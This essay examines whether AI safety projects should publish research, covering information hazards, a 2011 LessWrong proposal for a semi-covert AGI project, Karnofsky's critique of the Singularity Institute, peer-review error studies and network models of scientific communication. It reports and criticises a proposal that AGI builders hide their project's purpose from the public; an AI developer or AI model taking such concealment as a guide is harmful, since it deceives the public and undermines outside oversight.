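# Should a Safety Project Publish Its Research? Outside Feedback, Public Trust, Information Hazards and Self-Censorship

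## What a safety project decides when it publishes or withholds

A safety project is an organisation or team whose stated aim is to make a dangerous technology, usually artificial intelligence (AI), safe. It has to decide how much of its research outsiders may see, a choice biologists and nuclear physicists have also faced about their own work. Most scientists publish by default, because their careers depend on it and because other researchers can then check the work and build on it. A safety project also has to consider that its findings may help people who would build the technology carelessly, and that its plans may alarm the public or a government. But if it keeps everything to itself, only its own members can catch its mistakes, and outsiders have to take its good intentions on trust.

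Disclosure comes in degrees. From the most closed to the most open, a project can:

1. keep a result within the team that produced it;
2. share it within the organisation, so that colleagues on other teams can criticise and use it;
3. show it to chosen outsiders, for example a few academics, another laboratory or a government agency;
4. publish it in part or late, for example by announcing that a method works and keeping back the details, or by releasing a paper a year after finishing it;
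5. publish it in full, with the reasoning behind it, for anyone to read.

Closed research stays inside the organisation unless the organisation decides to release it. Restricted disclosure means that chosen outsiders see a result, or that the public sees only part of it. Publication, with no qualifier, means that anyone can read both the result and the reasoning. A project can become more open later, but it cannot recall a paper once others have copied it, which is a reason to wait in doubtful cases. Waiting can also do harm, since an error that a reader would have caught in the first month may shape a year of later work.

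The decision also depends on the kind of information involved. A result might be a theorem about when an AI system will obey its operators. The method is the procedure that produced the result, which other people can often use for their own purposes. Failures are approaches that did not work, and few groups in any field write them up. Strategy is a project's plans and its reasons for them. Incidents include accidents, leaks and thefts. A project may treat these very differently. At the Singularity Institute, an early AI safety charity, a staff member promised supporters a web page with the strategic plan and tax filings, but opposed publishing the minutes of board meetings because frank remarks about possible hires could hurt feelings and damage relationships.

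People stay silent for three main reasons. The first is the time it takes to write for strangers and answer them. The second is that the information itself could do harm. A risk that arises from the spread of true information is usually called an information hazard. The third is fear of punishment. Researchers self-censor when they withhold a result they think is true and useful because they fear losing a job, a grant or the tolerance of a government.

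A project may withhold research because writing takes effort, because publication could do harm, or because it fears punishment, and each reason calls for a different response. Money or an easier format can reduce the work of writing, but neither reduces an information hazard, which depends on what the result enables and who reads it. Fear of punishment depends on who has the power to punish, and the public may lose a good deal from the silence, because the information would have done no harm. A rough test is to imagine that writing took no time and nobody could retaliate. Any remaining reason for silence is a concern about harm. In practice these motives mix, and a group that fears retaliation may tell itself that its work is too dangerous to publish.

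### The argument of 2011

The dispute over openness in AI safety took shape around the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The charity analyst Holden Karnofsky (2012) summarised the Institute's reasoning in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. Within 20 to 100 years, somebody might build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as a computer vastly more intelligent than humans in every relevant way. Humans could not stop such a machine from pursuing its goals, and those goals would be disastrous unless its builders took great care. The Institute therefore wanted a theory of "Friendly" AI, which it could use to build the machine itself or pass on to others who might. A group that wants to build AGI first has a motive to hide its progress, but it must share some of its work if it also wants to teach other builders.

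*Self-improving AGI*, a 2011 post by a member of LessWrong, a discussion site used by the Institute's staff and supporters, proposed that people who work on AGI should eventually keep a low profile. The author thought that talk of self-improving machines did no harm at the time because outsiders took it for science fiction. Once robots became common, however, people would see that the danger was real and turn against the builders, and it would be too late to persuade them. The author cited polls in which belief in creationism among Americans had fallen only from 45 to 40 per cent in thirty years, and argued that a worldwide majority in favour of AGI would require a much larger shift in opinion. Foreign governments were another danger, because they would react if an American company or institute were building something more destructive than a nuclear warhead.

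The author's remedy was a semi-covert international project modeled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Its members would say they were working on roughly human-level AI and not mention self-improvement. The author favored open discussion for now, because it still brought in recruits and money at little risk, and thought it would be time to reconsider in perhaps a decade.

Most of this argument rests on the fear that the public and foreign states would punish the project. When a commenter suggested open-source development, the author raised an information hazard, replying that nobody develops biological weapons that way because someone could steal the code and release an unsafe version. The fear of public anger calls for more secrecy than the fear of theft, which would justify withholding the code. To avoid that anger, the project would have to hide what it is building, and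 so deceive people about its purpose.

The fullest reply came from the commenter JoshuaZ, who argued that almost all code contains mistakes and that their number falls as more people read it. For this reason, JoshuaZ said, cryptographers distrust any system whose makers have not published it completely. Another commenter objected that people could run the flawed predecessors of today's trusted ciphers without ruining the world, whereas a flawed first run of an AGI could ruin it. That difference is real, but a closed team also gets only one first run, and fewer people will have read its code. Secrecy can, however, stop others from copying an unfinished design and running it. One participant thought that such copies would fail for lack of marketing and support, but that hardly helps if a single copy could do the damage.

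JoshuaZ also pointed out that secret teams cannot warn each other. Suppose three teams each have an insight that, by itself, leads to an AGI that seems benign but is not. Any of them might cause a disaster working alone, but they would be more likely to build a safe AGI if they pooled what they knew. Sharing would also help when one team learns that a line of research is dangerous while others are still pursuing it. This is an argument especially for disclosing failures, and a project could accept it while keeping its successes secret.

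JoshuaZ ended the reply by arguing that if outsiders even suspect a project has lied about what its machine could do, they will trust its other claims less. JoshuaZ added that the author, having publicly argued for concealment, would now be a liability to any AGI project, because people would doubt the project's openness even if it hid nothing. The author accepted the points about errors and warnings, and added that the backlash would be fatal if someone discovered the truth or a team member leaked it. This concession weakens the proposal a good deal, because the plan works only if scientists and officials from many countries keep the secret to the end.

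One commenter doubted that anyone could keep such a secret now that the internet exists. A later essay, *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, gives a reason to think that a company might. An AGI could take over much of the research, so fewer people would need to know than in earlier secret projects such as Google's Dragonfly and Maven. The essay predicts that the leaders of any AGI project will try to hide it for as long as they can because they fear a public backlash, competitors racing harder, and a shutdown. The 2011 author offered similar motives as grounds for a policy.

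The participants in 2011 had little except analogies to predict how the public would behave. The author recalled that people had dismissed claims that CERN's collider might destroy the world once enough physicists had reassured them. A commenter replied that people had at first been enthusiastic about nuclear weapons. Neither example settles much, since the Institute believed that AGI was dangerous, while the CERN physicists did not believe this about their collider.

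### The Institute's answer

Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published his critique in May 2012. According to the Alignment Forum's page *Holden Karnofsky*, it became the most-upvoted article ever on LessWrong. He had read a very large share of the Institute's public arguments and still found no clear answer to his three main objections. He also thought that the Institute passed up chances to test itself by outside standards and gave low priority to engaging its critics. A theft in 2009 had cost the Institute $118,803, about 22 per cent of that year's budget. He had seen no authorised public account of the theft that satisfied him, though he accepted that some details might have to be withheld.

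Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's executive director, read a draft and largely conceded the point, saying that the complaints were either correct, or incorrect but not yet clearly answered in the Institute's writing. It is hard to find an information hazard in any of this. Publishing an account of a theft would not help anyone build AGI, and a shortage of time or a wish to avoid embarrassment explains the silence better. However, Karnofsky did not think that readers alone would make the Institute's plan safe. He put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90 per cent even if 100 of the world's most able people with relevant experience had checked its proof that an AGI was Friendly, because nobody would have tested the theory by experiment.

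Supporters of the Institute were asking similar questions. The LessWrong series *AI Risk and Opportunity* lists, among the open problems in strategy, which research problems are safe to discuss and which are potentially dangerous. In *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, Sotala and a co-author argued that the Institute led in safety theory but had no reason to expect a lead in building AGI, and that a team that ignored safety would probably finish first. They therefore recommended that the Institute offer its theoretical insights to other AI researchers, who could use them in their own safety mechanisms. They also warned that the Institute's eventual proof of safety might be wrong. In the discussion below the post, a cryptography researcher recalled a false theorem that had passed peer review at a major journal. The error was discovered when a student tried to implement the theorem for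 a thesis.

In early 2013, the Institute said it would decide case by case whether to keep research secret. Its staff were about to meet Eliezer Yudkowsky, its best-known researcher, to decide whether to publish one piece of progress. They planned to discuss low-risk questions in public, and Yudkowsky was already writing a series on open problems. The Institute did not expect its own AGI design to lead the field. It hoped to build relationships with leading AGI researchers and share its safety work with them while watching for information hazards, which might require it to limit what it disclosed. A wider campaign seemed premature because it would not win over even a tenth of the most intelligent AI researchers without clearer arguments and more visible progress.

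MIRI did not make closed research its default until 2018, so in 2013 it still decided case by case whether to publish each result. Its stated criterion was the risk from the information, but it set no threshold, and insiders applied the criterion. A critic on LessWrong complained that the Institute used talk of dangerous knowledge to excuse its lack of published research. The charge may have been unfair, but outsiders had no good way to check it because they could not easily tell a project that was withholding good results from one that had none.

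### Two tools for weighing a case

A project that decides case by case has to compare uncertain gains with uncertain losses. The standard method is to calculate the expected value of each option by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. For example, a commenter replying to *Self-improving AGI* reasoned that secrecy benefits a project that is right about everything and has all the money it needs, because the project avoids interference, but that a project that is wrong loses the outsiders who would have found its errors.

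Here is an example with invented numbers. A project's members have finished a design and think there is a 40 per cent chance that it contains a serious error. Outside readers would find such an error half the time, and finding it is worth 100 units. If the design is sound, publication brings a 10 per cent chance of hostile interference, which would do 150 units of harm.

Expected gain from publishing: 0.4 × 0.5 × 100 = 20

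Expected loss from publishing: 0.6 × 0.1 × 150 = 9

Publication comes out ahead by 11 units. If the members put the chance of error at only 10 per cent, the expected gain falls to 5, the expected loss rises to 13.5, and they should keep the design closed. The expected gain and loss are equal when the chance of error is about 23 per cent. The decision therefore depends on how likely the members think they are to be wrong. A closed group is badly placed to judge this, and an overconfident team can do the arithmetic correctly and still make the wrong decision.

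The other tool is the likelihood ratio, which tells an observer how far to change a belief when new evidence arrives. First state the belief as odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Then divide the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. This second figure is the likelihood ratio, and the rule is:

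New odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose an outsider thinks a project is 80 per cent likely to be honest, which is odds of 4 to 1, and then learns that it concealed how powerful its system was. If an honest project would do this with probability 0.1 and a dishonest one with probability 0.6, the likelihood ratio is 1/6. The odds of honesty fall from 4 to 2/3, and the probability falls from 80 to 40 per cent. JoshuaZ warned of this kind of loss of trust.

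The size of the fall depends on how differently the two kinds of project behave. If honest projects concealed such things as often as dishonest ones, the ratio would be 1 and the discovery would change nothing. The same applies to good news. A promise of good faith that any project could make has a ratio close to 1, and publication is evidence of good motives only to the extent that a project with bad motives would be less likely to publish.

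## How outside criticism corrects a group's errors

The worked example above assumed that outside readers would find a serious error half the time. Much of the case for publishing depends on that figure, which is realistic only if outsiders notice things that a project's members miss.

Outside critics can help a group correct its errors in three ways. First, each critic is an extra reader, who may catch a mistake that earlier readers missed through haste or bad luck. Second, outsiders may not share an assumption that everyone in the group holds, so they may notice errors that the group's members are unlikely to see. Suppose a team believes that two techniques will combine into a powerful AI system. A researcher elsewhere may know that people have tried the combination and failed, which rechecking within the team would not reveal. Third, a group that has to explain itself to strangers must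 write down steps that colleagues take for granted, and it may find a mistake before anyone else reads the text.

A project can get some of this criticism without publishing. It can hire more staff to read its work and have them write careful memos to each other. But new staff tend to pick up the assumptions of the people who hired them, so it usually takes an outsider to notice a blind spot. A few reviewers with confidential access might be enough.

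### The arithmetic of extra reviewers

Suppose that each reviewer catches a given flaw with probability p, and that the reviewers work independently, so that a miss by one does not change the chances of the next. Each reviewer misses the flaw with probability 1 − p. The probability that all n reviewers miss it is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, and the probability that at least one of them catches it is therefore:

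P(caught) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each reviewer independently has a 30 per cent chance of catching any given flaw, three reviewers will together catch about 66 per cent of flaws, five will catch 83 per cent and ten will catch 97 per cent. On these assumptions, a team of ten would gain little from outside reviewers.

The assumption of independence fails if the members of a team have the same training and beliefs. In another example, again with invented numbers, 40 per cent of flaws come from assumptions that all ten insiders share, and no insider can see these flaws. Each insider catches each of the other flaws with probability 0.3. Each outsider has the same probability of catching any flaw, including those the insiders can't see.

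| Reviewers | Found among flaws that insiders can see | Found among flaws that insiders cannot see | Found among all flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten insiders | 97% | 0% | 58% |
| Thirteen insiders | 99% | 0% | 59% |
| Ten insiders and three outsiders | 99% | 66% | 86% |

The ten insiders find 97 per cent of the 60 per cent of flaws that they can see, or about 58 per cent of all flaws. Adding three more insiders raises that total by about one percentage point, while adding three outsiders instead raises it by about 27, nearly all from flaws the team could not see.

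Outside criticism can work even if the outsiders are less skilled than the insiders. If each outsider catches a flaw with probability 0.1, the total caught is still about 70 per cent. Whether the outsiders think differently from the insiders matters more. If the outsiders also miss half of the flaws that insiders cannot see, because the project chose its critics from among its friends, the total falls from 86 to about 73 per cent.

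A project cannot measure its own blind spots directly. It can count how many of its known serious mistakes came to light only because of an outsider, but this leaves out mistakes nobody has found yet. The formula also counts a flaw as dealt with once somebody notices it, but in practice the authors must then read the criticism, understand it and accept it.

### Groups and individuals on logic puzzles

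Psychologists have tested whether people accept good criticism by giving them puzzles to solve alone and then in groups. The best known of these puzzles is the selection task, which Peter Wason introduced in 1966. In a typical version, four cards show A, D, 4 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the rule is that a card with a vowel has an even number on the other side. Participants must say which cards they need to turn over to find out whether the rule is true. The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Many people choose A and 4, although nothing on the back of the 4 could break it.

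*Reasoning as a social competence* reports that only about 10 per cent of people solve the standard version of the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle, and that groups sometimes do better than any of their members. When Moshman and Geil asked people to discuss the task in small groups in 1998, 70 to 80 per cent solved it, compared with 10 to 20 per cent of the same or similar people working alone. Later experiments found smaller gains. The success rate rose from 9 to 50 per cent in a 2007 study by Maciejovsky and Budescu, and from 20 to 63 per cent in a 2016 study by Mercier and colleagues. Most people, including psychologists who study reasoning, underestimate how much discussion helps on this task, so a closed team may well undervalue it too.

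A group might do better because its members recognise a good argument, or only because they follow whoever sounds most sure. Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, tried to separate these explanations. In their main puzzle, Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes. If Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, who is not. If she is unmarried, Paul is looking at her. Most people answer that they cannot tell, because they do not know whether Linda is married.

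The researchers gave this puzzle to 215 people online, then showed each of them one argument against their answer. The argument came from another participant, with no sign of how confident that person had been. Of the 166 people who had given the usual wrong answer, 65 (39 per cent) changed their minds. None of the 19 who had solved the puzzle did. People who had been very sure of the wrong answer were as likely to change it as people who had been less sure.

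To check whether the wording of the argument was responsible for the result, the researchers changed the question so that "cannot be determined" became the right answer, then showed the same arguments to a new group. Only one of the 26 people who had answered correctly switched. The researchers also worried that they might have picked an unusually persuasive argument. When they drew five arguments at random from those earlier participants had written, 41 of 83 people with the wrong answer changed their minds, somewhat more than before.

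In the next experiment, Swiss students worked on the puzzle alone and then in groups of three to five. The analysis covered 87 students in 22 groups. Alone, 22 per cent gave the right answer with a sound reason, and after discussion 63 per cent did. Eleven groups had at least one member who had already solved the puzzle, and all 11 adopted the right answer. In five of them, one person persuaded companions who all agreed on the same wrong answer. In four of the 11, the most confident member had not solved the puzzle beforehand. (The count omits a group that followed the logic but objected that "married" and "not married" might not cover widowers.) The students also learned from the discussion, since 39 per cent then solved two new puzzles of the same type by themselves.

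The other 11 groups are more relevant to a closed project because none of their members had seen the answer. Only three of these groups found it, about a quarter, whereas every group with one member who had seen the answer succeeded. The 11 groups closely resemble a team with a shared blind spot, although the samples are small and the students had no careers or reputations tied to their first answer.

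There is also a little evidence that explaining an answer can lead people to change it. In pilot studies for the online experiment, around 5 per cent of people changed their answer while writing a justification, before they had seen any argument against it. Many more, 39 per cent, changed their answer in response to someone else's argument. But the justifications were only a sentence or two long, and a research plan has many more steps at which its writers might notice a gap.

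A single printed argument convinced fewer than half of the people who had the wrong answer, while discussion convinced every group that had a member with the right one. Trouche and colleagues suggest that discussion works better because people can rephrase their arguments and answer objections. If so, a stranger's comment on a published paper is a weak form of criticism, and a project will learn more by discussing its work with critics.

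#### Why other people's arguments get a stricter hearing

Hugo Mercier, one of the three researchers, and the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber explain the success of discussion by arguing that people evolved the ability to reason mainly in order to exchange arguments with others, and that they use it poorly when thinking alone. Someone trying to convince a listener looks for reasons on their own side and stops at the first one that seems good enough, since the listener will object if it is not. The listener can be harmed by accepting a bad argument, and so examines the reasons more carefully. The same person can therefore be stricter when reading someone else's argument than when writing their own.

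On this account, a team that agrees on its main assumptions is badly placed to check them. Every member is on the author's side, so long meetings may only produce more reasons for what they already believe. A critic who disagrees already has a motive to look for the weak step in the argument, so they do not need to be cleverer than the team.

The puzzle experiments fit the theory but test only part of it. They showed that people can tell a good argument from a bad one when a stranger supplies it. They did not test whether people judge the same argument differently depending on whether they think it is their own or someone else's. The claim about evolution is harder to test, but a safety project does not need to settle it, because the advice to seek out people who disagree would be the same if the habit came from schooling.

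A more serious limit is that anyone can demonstrate the answers to these puzzles in a few sentences. Trouche and colleagues chose them for that reason, to give arguments the best chance. In other studies confidence mattered more. In 1997 Zarnoth and Sniezek gave pairs of people a series of problems, including easy mathematical ones. When the more confident partner was right, all 24 pairs adopted that partner's answer, but when the more confident partner was wrong, seven of 12 pairs adopted the wrong answer. Aramovich and Larson found in 2013 that a person who alone had the right answer often failed to speak up when not very sure of it.

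In a later review of the evidence, Moshman concluded that small groups are sometimes more rational than any of their members and sometimes less, depending on their size, their circumstances and whether people respect each other's reasons. Some errors in safety research are easier for outside readers to demonstrate than others. A reader can point to the line where a proof has a gap, but can't settle a disagreement about how soon someone will build AGI in the same way, so the project may go on believing its most confident member.

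### Planted errors in journal papers

In the puzzle experiments, someone only had to find one mistake, and everyone knew there was a right answer. Reviewers of a scientific paper don't know how many mistakes it contains, if any. The *BMJ*, a British medical journal, planted errors in papers to measure how well reviewers caught them.

In 1998 Godlee and two colleagues inserted eight weaknesses into a paper that the journal had accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers, 221 of whom returned a report. On average, the reviewers commented on two of the eight. Neither removing the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports changed how many weaknesses they found.

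*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reported a larger trial with 607 reviewers. Each was due to receive the same three papers, and every paper contained nine major and five minor errors. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, between 418 and 522 reviewers examined each paper. They found on average 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Two groups of reviewers received training between papers. Soon afterwards, they found about three major errors, compared with 2.13 for the untrained group, but this benefit had disappeared six months later.

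Other tests gave similar results. Reviewers for the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* missed two thirds of the ten major errors in a manuscript, and about 7 per cent of them recommended accepting it. Smith (2006), the former editor of the *BMJ*, recalled in *Peer review* that no reviewer in the journal's studies ever found all the errors, some found none, and most found about a quarter.

The value of p in the invented example is therefore roughly right for this kind of work. If each reviewer catches a major error with probability 0.29, the average for the first paper in the 2008 trial, two reviewers would catch about half of the errors and three would catch 64 per cent. A project should therefore not be very reassured when two or three referees raise no objection.

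The formula probably makes even this look better than it is, because some errors are much easier to find than others. The error that reviewers in the 2008 trial noticed most often was biased randomisation, a fault in how a study assigns patients to treatments. Over 60 per cent of those who rejected a paper mentioned it, compared with fewer than 40 per cent of those who did not reject it. They were worse at noticing errors about the context of the study. Suppose that each reviewer has a 0.6 chance of catching any error in one half of the total and no chance of catching those in the other half. The average is still 0.3, so by the formula ten reviewers should find 97 per cent of errors, but they would find only about 50 per cent. A whole profession can miss the same kind of error, in which case a project needs readers from another profession.

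Reviewers also disagree about whether a paper is any good. Smith writes that they agree on publication only slightly more often than chance, and he quotes one reviewer who found a paper extremely muddled and another who found it clear. *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection* cites many studies with low agreement between reviewers at journals, academic conferences and grant panels, so one set of reviewers may accept a paper that another would reject. This is bad for an author who needs a verdict, but it may be less of a problem for one who wants to find errors, because a second reader who always noticed the same things as the first would add nothing. However, agreement on a verdict is a poor guide to whether reviewers notice the same things, since two reviewers can reject a paper for different reasons.

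Reputation also affects what faults critics find. Smith describes an experiment by Peters and Ceci, who took 12 psychology papers from prestigious institutions, replaced the names of the authors and institutions with invented ones, and resubmitted the papers to the journals that had published them. Three journals recognised the papers. Eight of the other nine rejected them, citing poor quality. So a famous laboratory may hear fewer objections than its work deserves, while an obscure safety project may get many that teach it little about its own mistakes.

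All these trials tested a few invited reviewers, whereas publication lets many more people check the work. Readers who want to use a result, like the student in section 1 who tried to implement a false theorem, also have a stronger motive to check it than an unpaid referee does. Smith suggests that journals might do best to review papers quickly and lightly, then let the wider world criticise them. *The present and future of peer review*, published in 2025, adds that journals have been retracting articles at an increasing rate, which suggests that reviews before publication often miss important errors. It also says that reviewers who can judge every part of a specialised paper are hard to find. An open paper may reach someone who understands the part that the referees did not, though there is no guarantee that this person will read it or respond.

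### Ten years of public reasoning at Open Philanthropy

Karnofsky's experience suggests that such a person seldom turns up. In 2007, five years before his critique of the Singularity Institute, he accused large foundations of "mind-blowing arrogance" for keeping their reasoning confidential. He believed then that useful knowledge is widely spread and nobody can predict who will have it, so the best way to reach the truth is to explain one's views in detail to as many people as possible. He also thought foundations had little to lose by doing so. GiveWell, and later the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, worked hard to explain their reasoning publicly.

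In 2017 he reported that he had changed his mind. Open Philanthropy had already described the costs of openness in posts in 2014 and 2016, but he was most surprised by how small the benefit was. After nearly a decade, he could hardly think of a case in which a public comment from an unexpected source had raised an important new consideration and changed the organisation's views. The organisation did change its views and receive valuable criticism, but through a few well-informed people who followed the work closely and usually had some private relationship with the staff. Other people's comments were mostly reasonable but familiar, seemingly unreasonable, or hard to understand.

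The result of Karnofsky's experiment is the best evidence against the idea that publication corrects errors. He had wanted the experiment to succeed, had argued for it in public, and had kept at it for years. Open Philanthropy had published lists of questions and asked for help with them. He compared the result to academia, where people who know a subject deeply are rarely persuaded by people who do not. He thought he would not have had much to offer either if he had stayed in finance and followed the work only occasionally.

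Karnofsky's account is still one man's recollection, with no count of comments received or views changed, and the organisation being criticised also judged the criticism. He conceded that the critics may have been right in many cases and that he may have been at fault for not learning from them. Comments from outsiders with nothing new to offer will seem familiar or wrong, but comments that identify a blind spot may also seem wrong, or incomprehensible, to the people who have it. His account is therefore weak evidence about what outsiders know, but stronger evidence about what an organisation learns from them, which is what matters for correcting errors.

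Karnofsky also suggested that he had valued public discussion when he was an outsider who needed information, and valued it less once he could get the information privately. He thought this partly explained the change but wasn't the main reason. A less charitable commenter observed that people tend to reconsider their course less often as they grow older and more influential, and that they give all sorts of reasons for it. Karnofsky agreed that his views might harden, but he doubted that arguing in public would do much to prevent it.

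#### Where informed critics come from

Several commenters replied that Karnofsky's way of classifying critics could hide the value of publishing. A stranger reads something the organisation has published, becomes interested, learns the subject and gets in touch. By the time this person has a useful objection, the staff know them and no longer count them as an unexpected source. Public comments could then look worthless even if publication had produced every useful critic. One commenter compared this with Y Combinator, a startup investor that reads about ten thousand applications a year from anyone who fills in a form. Most venture investors rely on personal referrals and pay little attention to applications sent through their websites. The poor quality of those applications does not show that an open form cannot work, because good applicants do not bother with a form that nobody reads.

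Karnofsky accepted much of this. He had already written in his post that public writing attracted people who later became informed critics, and he wondered how the next generation of critics would develop if all serious conversations took place in private. He replied that the argument supports publishing enough to interest such people, but does not require an organisation to publish all its reasoning or answer every objection.

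That seems right about the amount. But people who join in this way have usually liked what they read. Karnofsky wrote that the organisation's public material helped it to connect with people who deeply shared its values and approach. These people are also the most likely to share its assumptions. In the invented example above, outsiders who had half of the team's blind spots raised the share of flaws found to 73 per cent instead of 86. A project that relies on its admirers for criticism would therefore benefit from finding some readers who know the subject and dislike its approach.

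Other replies questioned how much Open Philanthropy's experience can tell us about publication in general. A critic pointed out that it had tried only one style of openness. For comparison, programmers who publish their code sometimes receive many corrections from strangers and sometimes none, so a few projects would be a poor basis for judging the whole practice. The same critic complained that Open Philanthropy's recent posts were too vague to attract useful objections, and listed four vague posts, which averaged 4 comments, and four specific ones, which averaged about 16.

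These figures are weak evidence, because the critic chose the posts and another commenter thought that flawed or controversial posts attract the most discussion whatever their value. Karnofsky denied writing vaguely to avoid criticism. He said the broad posts summarised views that rested on many premises, which he could not set out in full. But readers can only correct a claim that is specific enough to be wrong. A safety project that publishes a proof or the code of an experiment gives outsiders something they can check, so it may get more useful feedback than a foundation that explains its general outlook. It should expect less help with strategy, because only its staff know most of the relevant context.

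Another commenter thought the value of rare contributions was easy to underestimate. Even if a useful stranger appears only once in several years, their correction may prevent a very damaging mistake. Karnofsky's report does not rule this out, because ten years is a short time to observe rare events. But to benefit, a project has to keep reading all the comments, and someone on its staff has to recognise the useful one.

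#### What readers gain

Many who replied to Karnofsky were grateful for the research, whatever its authors had gained from it. One said that Open Philanthropy had saved them months of work, and that they would often have reached worse conclusions alone. Others started with its short reviews when looking into a new area, or had relied on its reports about biological risks and its notes from conversations with experts. One commenter had asked another foundation to let them post its grant write-ups online. The foundation refused, for reasons much like Karnofsky's, and kept sharing them with a select group of like-minded foundations.

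A commenter observed that as an organisation becomes more expert, it learns less from publishing while its readers learn more. An organisation that judges publishing only by the feedback it receives will therefore tend to publish less just when its work has become most useful to others. Karnofsky said that Open Philanthropy still preferred to publish when it saw a use for the material and no significant downside, and that the most helpful material was mostly not the riskiest.

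None of this corrects the author's own mistakes, but it may prevent other people's, depending on how results spread through a research field. A company can reasonably ignore that benefit when deciding what to publish. A safety project has less justification for ignoring it, because it may need other builders to use its work.

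## How sharing results affects a whole research field

A published result may stop other groups from repeating a mistake, but it can also lead them all to make the same mistake. Philosophers and economists study how this happens using models of researchers who share results through a network. In some of these models, more communication does not make a group more competent, because researchers who all see the same misleading result may all abandon the same good idea. This contradicts what Angere and Olsson (2016) describe as the common-sense view, that a group becomes more competent the more its members can communicate.

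### Four researchers and a new treatment

*The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman 2007) describes four medical researchers, A, B, C and D, who can each work on an established treatment or on a new one that might be better or worse. Each works on whichever treatment looks more promising to them. At the start, only C and D think the new treatment is probably better, so only they test it. Nobody learns anything about the new treatment from work on the old one.

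The new treatment is better, but both experiments come out slightly against it. Each result has a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2/3, or 4/9 for the two results combined. D's odds that the new treatment is better start at 0.66 to 0.34, or about 1.94. After D sees both results, the odds fall to about 0.86, a probability of 0.46.

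| Researcher | Belief at the start that the new treatment is better | After seeing only their own result | After seeing both results |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| D | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.46 |

If the four share their results, nobody still believes in the new treatment. They all go back to the old one and never find out that they were wrong. The chance of two misleading experiments in a row is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent, so this is not very rare. If D had not heard of C's experiment, D would have run another test, with a 60 per cent chance of a favourable result.

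Sharing helps when both results favour the new treatment, which has a 36 per cent chance of happening. If C and D report those results, A's belief rises to 0.53 and B's to 0.68, and all four are working on the better treatment after one round. If they don't, A and B stay with the worse one.

To see which effect matters more in the long run, Zollman simulated a model that the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal had published in 1998. Every researcher starts with a random belief about whether the uncertain option is better than the known one. In each round, they all try the option they prefer, look at their own results and those of their neighbours in the network, and update their beliefs by the odds rule from section 1. The simulation stops when everyone has given up on the uncertain option, or when everyone is more than 99.99 per cent sure that it is better. Zollman set up the model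 so that the uncertain option always was better, so giving up on it is always a mistake.

He compared three kinds of network, each with up to about ten researchers. In the cycle, researchers form a ring and see only their two neighbors' results. The wheel adds one person connected to everyone. In the complete network, everyone sees all the results. In 10,000 runs at each size, the cycle reached the truth most often and the complete network least often, but the complete network was by far the fastest when it succeeded. The wheel ranked between the other two in both reliability and speed.

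Zollman then tried every possible network of three to six researchers. The best predictor of success was the share of possible links that existed, and networks with fewer links did better. Whether a few people had most of the links made no difference. In a sparse network, a run of unlucky results reaches only some of the researchers, so somebody usually continues with the better option long enough for its results to improve. In a densely connected network, about four times as many researchers switched options after a disappointing round.

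He concluded that a field should prefer more isolated researchers when accuracy matters most, and more connected ones when speed matters or when its first guesses are probably close to the truth. Even isolated researchers need some contact with others, because someone completely cut off who finds the better option cannot tell anyone.

### How narrow the effect is

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran the simulations with other settings and found that the benefit of sharing less mostly disappeared. This weakens the case for a project to stay closed on the grounds that its silence protects the variety of approaches in the field.

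Zollman made the choice extremely hard by having the known option succeed 50 per cent of the time and the better one 50.1 per cent. Each researcher ran 1,000 trials per round, so the better option would produce 501 successes on average, but chance alone typically moves the count by about 16. Nearly half of all batches of 1,000 trials would therefore make the better option look worse than the known one. If the better option succeeded 52.5 per cent of the time, only about one batch in twenty would.

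Rosenstock and colleagues found that, with ten researchers and 1,000 trials each, the cycle's advantage over the complete network was below two percentage points when the better option succeeded 51 per cent of the time. They found no difference from 52.5 per cent upwards. The advantage also shrank as the researchers collected more data per round and as the community grew. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the cycle reached the truth in every run and the complete network in 99.12 per cent of runs, but the cycle took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the complete network.

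The effect appears only with a small community, small batches of data and two options of nearly equal merit. Zollman wrote that the ranking of the three networks stayed the same whatever the settings. Rosenstock and colleagues never saw that ranking reverse, but they could not detect any difference between the networks over most of the range they tested. The preprint of *In Epistemic Networks, is Less Really More?* called reducing communication "a robustly poor recommendation", a phrase missing from the abstract of the journal version.

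They also noted that the advice is odd because researchers who follow it would look at less data in just those cases where good data are hardest to get. A field could protect itself from bad luck while still letting everyone see all the results. It could require more evidence before anyone treats a question as settled, or it could include some stubborn or curious people who keep testing an option that others have dropped.

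Other changes to the model favour openness outright. Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman found in 2016 that complete networks did better than cycles when researchers often tried the option they thought worse. In a 2015 model by Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner, some members of the community only wanted to persuade the others of their own view, and more connected networks again did better.

AI safety probably resembles the hard cases in some respects. It has few researchers, and evidence on many of its questions is scarce and slow to arrive. A safety project therefore has some reason to worry that an early negative result, its own or someone else's, will lead the whole field to drop a promising method. But the project can publish the result, state the size of the experiment, warn how little it proves, and keep one team working on the method. This would preserve the variety that helps the field in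 the model, without withholding the result.

#### The present state of the models

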